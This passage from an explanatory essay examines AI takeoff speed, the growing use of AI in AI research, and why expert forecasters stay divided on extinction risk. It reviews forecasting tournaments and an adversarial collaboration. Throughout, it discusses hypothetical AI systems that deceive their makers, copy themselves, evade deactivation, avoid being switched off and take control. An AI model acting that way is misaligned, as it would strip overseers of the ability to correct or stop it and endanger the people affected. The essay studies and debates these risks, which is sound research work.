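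Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, doubts that one system could pull away from all the others. He argues that most innovations are small, come from many places, and are copied or bought by other firms, so a lone AI project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world, including everyone else's AI. But extrapolating from the earlier shifts to farming and to industry, he has suggested that the world economy could one day double in between a week and a month. He expects many owners to take part in that growth, with competition and law still in place.

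Critics reply that economic history is a poor guide to a process with a different mechanism, just as the growth rates of past economies would be a poor guide to the effects of a nuclear explosion. Hanson points out that the doom scenario needs several unusual assumptions, including that the owners of a rapidly improving AI fail to notice or control it. He has argued that firms will test their AI systems well, as they do with other software. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counts against that argument, although none of the agents involved became more powerful than its owners.

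Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world within years but disagrees about how it would get there. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that before anyone has an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will already be using one that is slightly worse. He also argues that with many companies competing, one team is unlikely to find a huge and profitable improvement that the others have missed. He responds to the evolutionary argument by saying that evolution never selected apes for science or engineering, so their abilities in those fields could jump when brains changed for other reasons, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start.

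People who believe in gradual takeoff can still see a serious risk. Christiano, who holds this belief, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Gradual progress gives people more warnings, but it helps only if they act on them.

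Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, has tried to replace these intuitions with explicit models. In 2025, its researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that a software-driven takeoff would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of it compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 percent. That is an enormous acceleration, but much slower than the overnight transformation in some older scenarios. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, even on conservative assumptions, technology as a whole is likely to make a century's worth of progress in a decade. It estimates that the intellectual labour AI can supply is growing more than twentyfold a year.

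In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. He doubts such growth because ideas get harder to find, any single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and physical resources run out. He also points out that decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess. A thousandfold increase in S might therefore be much less impressive than it sounds.

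Davidson and his colleagues do account for diminishing returns, since r measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's doubts apply more strongly to the assumption that r would stay above 1 for many doublings. They also apply mostly to the more extreme forecasts. Three years of progress in one year wouldn't require growth to continue for long, and might be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

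The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt a different link. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption usually takes decades, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and power plants. They also argue that intelligence by itself confers little power. A system needs access to money, machines and institutions, and people can restrict that access, audit what the system does and shut it down.

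Many economists expect something similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other experts to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists still forecast annual growth of only 3.5 percent, which would be high for a rich country but has happened before.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI research itself could accelerate, because the companies that do that research start using their new models almost immediately. A developer can go through ten generations of a technology in the decades a hospital takes to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system still has to leave the laboratory to do any harm, and that people control whether it does. Much of the disagreement is then about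 how reliable that control is, which is a question of security as much as of the speed of progress.

### What the 2026 measurements show

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report, from the company's figures, that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026).

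These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much faster research goes. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. Self-reports can also be wrong. In an experiment by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of early 2025 had sped them up when they had slowed them down. Today's systems are far better, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed. In 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive.

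Tests of results are more informative, but they support different conclusions. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an existing model through further training. The best score was 9.9 percent in September 2025, 23.2 percent in March 2026 and 44.7 percent in August 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Part of the last increase came from special software wrapped around the model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1 percent without it.

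METR got less impressive results when it tested AI models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at very roughly $2,500 for each further percent. Six AI models continued from a late stage of the contest with up to $10,000 of computing power and made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests how both results can be true. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples from the low branches. The robot fills baskets quickly in an untouched orchard but finds little where people have already picked the low fruit, and adding more such robots there doesn't help. Takeoff depends on whether new generations of AI can reach higher branches or only pick the low ones faster.

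Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue without additional people or chips, is a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1.

For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the last quantity at about 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

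The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain is only about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a more than ninefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The loop was therefore probably too weak to reach the threshold over this period, but they think it is getting stronger.

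How reassuring this is depends on uncertain inputs. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress run from about 2.5-fold, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. In the same formula, the lower estimate gives a threshold of about 18 percent per point and the higher one gives about 7 percent. The staff's own estimate of 9 percent exceeds the second threshold, so if both it and the tenfold figure are right, the loop is already self-sustaining. Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

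The result is compatible with the higher estimates of r in Chan and colleagues' paper, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present systems, which do only part of the research, already sustain an acceleration, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI has taken over all of it. AI could fail to sustain an acceleration in the first case and still sustain one in the second. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

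Outsiders depend heavily on the companies for the missing data, such as how much they spend on experiments and how much AI contributes to the research. The companies have commercial reasons to look advanced, so their claims deserve some suspicion. But the claims are more than advertising, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI that can fully build its own successors might make humans more likely to lose control.

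### How modest differences multiply

Two people can agree that a catastrophe requires six things to happen and still reach very different estimates of its probability. If one gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the result is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If the other gives each step 30 percent, the result is about 0.07 percent. The first result is about 360 times the second, although neither 80 nor 30 percent is an extreme opinion about a single uncertain question.

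The same thing happens with the six steps Joe Carlsmith used to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he originally put at about 5 percent. The sceptical and concerned columns below are invented, and both stay within 25 percentage points of Carlsmith's figure on every step.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Sceptical reader | Carlsmith | Concerned reader |
|---|---|---|---|
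| Building the relevant AI becomes feasible | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Some systems seek power in damaging ways | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Humanity permanently loses its power | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **0.6%** | **5%** | **24%** |

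The concerned reader's estimate is more than forty times the sceptic's, and each might think the other absurd if they compared only their final numbers. Comparing the rows would show them several ordinary disagreements, and they might be able to find evidence about some of these.

Takeoff speed affects several rows at once. In a fast takeoff, researchers have less time to learn how to align the systems, developers less time to notice that some of them are seeking power, and everyone less time to recover. Someone who becomes convinced that takeoff will be fast should usually raise all three probabilities. This is why one belief can change the total so much, and why multiplying the steps as if they were independent can mislead.

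### Does splitting the claim into steps bias the answer?

Almost any event will look improbable if someone divides it into enough steps and hesitates to give any of them a probability close to 100 percent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Soares has raised it against Carlsmith's method. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won, though one surprising outcome doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50 percent.

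The size of the error is easy to work out in a small example. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that a catastrophe needs three further steps. In a fast takeoff each step has an 80 percent chance, and in a slow one 30 percent. The true risk is

½ × 0.8^3 + ½ × 0.3^3 ≈ 27%.

If the first step has happened, the takeoff is probably a fast one, so the later steps become more likely. The correct figures are 55 percent for the first step, 66 for the second and 74 for the third. A careless forecaster who averages 80 and 30 and gives every step 55 percent gets 0.55^3, or about 17 percent, which is too low.

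A list of steps also describes only one path to catastrophe, and if others exist, the total risk is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. Soares goes further and thinks that people should start by asking what would have to go right. If survival needed six safeguards to hold, each with an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be 26 percent and the risk 74 percent. If catastrophe instead needed six steps with those same chances, the risk from that path would be 26 percent.

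Defenders of the stepwise method can reply that these are errors in using it. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, and a forecaster can write 95 percent where it is warranted, as he did in the last row. A second calculation can cover other routes to catastrophe. The alternative also has a well-known bias in the opposite direction, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed, coherent story. A story about an AI that deceives its makers, copies itself and takes over a factory is vivid, but each added detail makes it less likely.

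Soares's argument about safeguards can also be reversed. An AI could take over in many ways, but its attempt could also fail in many ways. It might run short of hardware, a test might expose it, or people might cut the power. Which framing is better depends on whether one failure of the safeguards is enough to destroy humanity or one success is enough to save it, and that depends partly on the speed of takeoff. If people have time to recover from failures, many things have to go wrong in a row, but if a single uncontrolled system can act faster than anyone can respond, one failure may be enough.

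The objection shows that a low product is weak evidence of low risk unless the forecaster has considered how the steps depend on one another, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022, about a year after he first released the report. That is double his earlier figure but still far from near-certain doom.

### How much the pace of progress explains

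In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecasters estimated the risk of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. These are the median experts' answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
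|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | About 12 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, describe scenarios with the same names in more detail. In their slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, as cheaply and reliably as a person. The best systems in 2026 already complete some research tasks of that length, so this scenario is close to one in which progress nearly stops.

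Assuming rapid progress raises the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 about fivefold. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30 percent if it is slow, with the rest coming from other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Optimists and pessimists both explained the increase by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

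Even a factor of five can't account for the widest gaps between individuals. Going from 2 to 10 percent raises the odds from 1:49 to 1:9, a little over fivefold. Going from 10 percent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent multiplies the odds again, by about 9,000. His estimate covers a somewhat longer period and the death of everyone, which if anything makes the gap harder to explain. An expert who was certain of rapid progress but otherwise shared the panel's typical views would still give a far lower estimate than his.

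This comparison may understate the effect of takeoff speed. The panel's rapid scenario ends with AI at or somewhat above the level of the best humans, which is roughly where a takeoff begins, so some experts may assume rapid progress until 2030 and no explosion afterwards. Asking them separately about a three-month takeoff and a thirty-year one might well produce a factor larger than five. The forecasts also don't separate the effect of speed from the effect of other things that may differ between a fast and a slow world, such as how recklessly companies compete.

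Even so, judging by the panel's written explanations, much of the remaining disagreement is about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected this, and others weren't convinced. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern for the economy. Experts disagreed about long-run growth and employment mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Two people can therefore agree on every date in a forecast of AI progress and still be far apart on the risk, because only one of them expects smaller disasters to make governments act in time.

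## Why does discussion between informed people not close the gap?

Two experiments have brought concerned and sceptical people together for weeks or months of argument, and in both the gap between their risk estimates hardly narrowed. In the second experiment, the two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well, and both expected very capable AI before 2100. Eight weeks of discussion did little to change their disagreements about how long such AI would take to become the dominant force in the world and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning about the future.

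### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of deliberation, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote a post on the results with the institute. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. In an ordinary forecasting contest, participants have a reason to keep good arguments secret, because convincing a rival only improves the rival's score.

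Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, above all about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The two groups were much closer about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

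Karger and colleagues say the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future, as Bayes' rule requires. It would be less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more when the outcome is too far off to prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts only about the long run, and also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The first observation is weaker support than it looks, because someone who sincerely expects a takeoff in the 2040s should make extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2025. It is harder to explain by sincere belief alone why they overestimated other people's forecasts.

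Critics blamed the tournament for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others said that the discussion had dwindled. The institute planned its next study partly to test these complaints.

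### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a study in which opponents work together and agree in advance on what evidence should shift each of their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Their paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

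The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and it expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of this second group. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world within decades, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for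 cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below one trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the control of machines would not count.

At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. In terms of odds, the concerned median was about 330 times the sceptical one at the start and about 210 times at the end.

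Even this small movement seems to have had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo, but the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

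When the institute asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32 percent and the median sceptic said 1 percent, so the gap wasn't only about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

The study sampled 22 people from the two ends of the debate, so it can't show whether people with middling estimates, such as the median AI researcher, change their minds. It is also a poor test of how persuasive the arguments for concern are, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose sceptics who had already heard many of them in the tournament and stayed sceptical. Readers argued about this under the institute's summary of the study. A superforecaster who had worked on the tournament thought that nobody should put much trust in a multi-step argument that leaves careful and capable people unmoved after many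 hours. A participant in the collaboration replied that failing to persuade random superforecasters is very different evidence from failing to persuade superforecasters selected for disagreeing. The superforecaster conceded the point about selection, but answered that those in the tournament had not been selected for scepticism and hadn't moved either.

The two results together are better evidence than either alone that the arguments, as people presented them in 2022 and 2023, didn't persuade superforecasters. They don't show how the same people would respond to the AI systems of 2026.

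Public audiences have the opposite bias. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk arrived far more worried than most AI researchers, so we can't learn from its answers how sceptical listeners respond to argument.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, every participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case well: many things would have to go wrong in a short time, killing everyone is very hard, the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and people would probably notice a dangerous AI and restrain it. The sceptics likewise knew that their opponents thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast, base rates were of little use for something unprecedented, and developers were under pressure to be careless. They also knew the argument from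 "instrumental convergence", which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

The first argument on the concerned group's own list was that *survival* requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case leaves this argument out. Nate Soares makes the same point about safeguards. The sceptics were also much more likely to say that one of the best arguments for concern is the need for caution about even a small chance of an extreme disaster. They apparently understood why someone would worry about AI better than why someone would put the risk at 25 percent.

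The researchers call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right, because they judged the summaries themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Still, most people on both sides were satisfied with their opponents, and after dozens of hours of work, a simple lack of engagement can't explain a gap this large.

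### Why the best cruxes close so little of the gap

A second possible explanation is that the groups expect different things in the next few years. If so, they could wait and see who was right. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and careful ones on four. They estimated how likely each event was to happen, nearly always by 2030, and what they would think the risk was if it did.

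A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as informative. Two disasters in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But the sceptics thought such disasters had only about a 0.2 percent chance of happening by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting for them.

The researchers therefore measured how much of a person's uncertainty a question would remove on average. In information theory, the uncertainty about an event with probability p is

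H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero if p is 0 or 1 and largest at one half. Take a participant who puts the risk at 20 percent, for an uncertainty of 0.500. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her risk estimate would then be 28 percent, and otherwise it would be 15.7 percent. Her average uncertainty after learning the answer would be

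0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) ≈ 0.490,

so the question removes about 2 percent of her uncertainty. That is comparable to the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group as a whole. If each participant could choose the question that was most informative to them personally, the median reduction would be about 5 percent for the concerned and 10 percent for the sceptics.

To see whether a question would bring two people closer together, the researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. The most promising question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. The middle pair for this question were "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and "Yael", a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. If the answer is yes, Blake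 stays near 0.2 percent and Yael goes up to 30.5 percent, so the gap *widens* to about 30.3 points. If the answer is no, Yael comes down to 19.4 percent and the gap narrows to 19.2 points. Their forecasts combine into a 22 percent chance of a yes, which gives an expected gap of

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than the current 22.7. The researchers measured the gap on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35 percent. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the chance that METR finds nothing and the concerned become slightly less worried.

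Other questions show why it is so hard to do better. These are the groups' median forecasts:

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned | Risk estimate if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
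| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| War between major powers lasting at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

A crux can settle a dispute only if both sides agree on what would follow from the answer. Imagine two people who agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. One thinks the explosion has a 1 percent chance and the other 44 percent, so their risk estimates are about 1 and 40 percent. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will almost agree. The participants in the study also disagreed about how likely the METR finding was, but even if it happened, their risk estimates would still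 be far apart, at 25 percent and 1 percent.

Probability theory also limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent therefore can't give herself more than a 10 percent chance of one day reaching 1 percent, because a higher chance would already put her present estimate above 0.1 percent.

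Some of the failure may come from the wording of the questions. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may read "evades deactivation" and imagine a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may imagine a test that a harmless program passes on a technicality. The researchers raise this possibility and also admit they may have missed better questions. With only 11 people on each side, chance could have produced much of the ranking of the cruxes.

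Settling whether AI will transform the economy would leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved, which is surprising given how often people argue about the economic question. Faster American growth would not change the median participant's view of the risk in either group. Every sceptic thought explosive world growth less likely than every concerned participant did, but people on the same side disagreed about what it would imply. Across both groups, it would make ten participants more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would mean that very powerful AI was running uncontrolled, and others that people had learned to control it.

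### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on dates

The groups agree more on some longer-term questions. The institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 percent.

The groups also gave similar answers about bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant thought there was a 40 percent chance that AI would bring about at least one of them, and the median sceptic 30 percent. But they expected them at very different times:

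| When AI causes a bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' medians add up to more than 30 percent because the median person is different in each row.)

The two groups' totals are similar, but the groups fear different things. The sceptics put the chance of a collapse in well-being through the misuse of AI before 2100 at 4 percent, and the concerned put it at 2 percent. For AI deliberately killing everyone before 2100, the median was 0.02 percent among the sceptics and 12 percent among the concerned. So the groups agree that AI could do great harm in some form, at some time, but they disagree widely about extinction.

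The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Not everyone thought such a change would be bad.

Someone who gives powerful AI a 90 percent chance by 2100 but doesn't expect it to take over the direction of the world until 2450 expects an extremely slow takeoff, or none. The sceptics' reasons were mostly practical. A long tail of important tasks might still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots are harder to build than programs that reason, AI might run out of useful training data, and people might choose not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely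 deployed, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. The two groups in effect agree that AGI is coming, but disagree about takeoff and what happens after it.

Several sceptics disliked the implication that they were unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

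### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues see two different starting points behind these forecasts. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a forecast of human extinction within decades would need exceptional evidence. The concerned began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous AI behaviour in the real world first.

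This may be why explaining the argument again doesn't help. A sceptic can follow every step, see no obvious error, and still conclude that the argument probably has an undiscovered flaw, because most arguments of this kind about the future have failed. To the concerned, this looks like refusing to engage. They can answer that anyone reasoning this way would also have dismissed correct warnings about unprecedented events, since there is no experience to draw on before the first case.

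The difference may not be one of worldview. One commenter on the institute's summary objected that the concerned might trust long arguments only about AI, in which case they would be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another suggested that the concerned need long arguments because they expect a break with the past and have to explain why, whereas people who expect continuity can point to the record. The superforecaster quoted earlier accepted this but thought it didn't strengthen the case for concern, because an argument isn't more reliable just because its conclusion is harder to support. He found a much shorter argument more persuasive than any of the complicated ones: if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up in charge.

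That short version weakens the contrast considerably, because it rests on a rough base rate, the history of conquest, as much as on theory. The sceptics' case also depends on a chain of assumptions, since "someone will notice the danger in time and stop it" is a prediction with several steps.

### The same dispute in podcast interviews

Koçak and colleagues studied the disagreement without asking the opponents to meet. Their sample of Lex Fridman interviews covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately identified each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

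The current version of the study sorts premises into five types: claims of fact, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. Yann LeCun uses the first three in one of his arguments. He makes the factual claim that countermeasures have historically followed breakthroughs, forecasts that people will have AI assistants as clever as any AI that attacks them, and makes the causal claim that these assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. An example of a value judgement is that extinction is unacceptable.

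The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82 percent of the pairs, one person couldn't consistently have held both conclusions. For those, the models looked for the premises that clashed and set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Here is how the remaining "root" disagreements compare with the premises the speakers used:

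| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. In particular, they disagreed about whether AI is a designed object that its makers can control or a process whose abilities emerge in ways nobody foresees. They spent a lot of time on facts but seldom disagreed about them, and only a small share of their disagreements were about definitions. The researchers say values seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions, although that sample was too small to be sure.

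Like the adversarial collaboration, the study found little conflict over values, and it covers far more people. But the podcast's host chooses the guests, and the show leans towards science and technology. The models also had to fill in at least one unspoken premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but that check didn't cover the later step of deciding where two arguments clash.

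A more basic limit is that the method covers only disagreements about premises. Two people may accept the same premises and differ only in how much confidence they place in a long argument from them. This was one of the main differences in the adversarial collaboration, and it fits none of the five types.

### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Adversarial collaboration doesn't usually lead people in other fields to give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Some said they had changed their minds and others said they hadn't. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away understanding the problem better, including when their theory holds.

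This probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody from a project that had collapsed replied. By that standard, the AI collaboration's failure to convert anyone is fairly ordinary. But unlike the AI participants, the scholars in the other projects could run an experiment. Two psychologists who disagree about whether eye movements help memory can test volunteers, even if they then argue about the result. The AI participants had nothing to test within eight weeks, and could only ask what they would think if something happened by 2030.

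Looking for a test that both sides accept can also lead to testing side issues. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this risk in a project on theories of consciousness, which looked for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. The METR question has some of this weakness. Both sides accept it as relevant, but the result could leave open whether AI would want to harm anyone, or whether people would stop it.

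### Priors, unspoken reasons and loyalty

The groups may still disagree because they started from different priors, meaning their credences before they heard the evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must agree if they start with the same priors, know each other's conclusions and know each other to be rational. It also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. People with different priors can reason perfectly and still disagree widely. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The concerned group's median would rise from 25 to 77 percent and the sceptical group's from 0.1 to about 1 percent. Both groups would have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but the gap between them would have tripled in percentage points.

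Different priors help explain why the gap persists, but informed people must also disagree about what the evidence means. If they differed only in their priors, the same news would move everyone's estimate of the risk in the same direction. Explosive economic growth would instead raise some estimates and lower others, even within the same group.

A second possibility is that people have reasons they can't fully put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it, and may be right without being able to convince a doctor. Someone who has spent years forecasting politics or working with AI systems might have a similar sense of which predictions come true. This would explain how participants could recite the other side's arguments and remain unmoved, because their own views rested on reasons they couldn't state. But a prejudice feels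 much the same to the person who holds it. A nurse finds out within days whether her hunches are good, while nobody gets that feedback about AI takeoffs.

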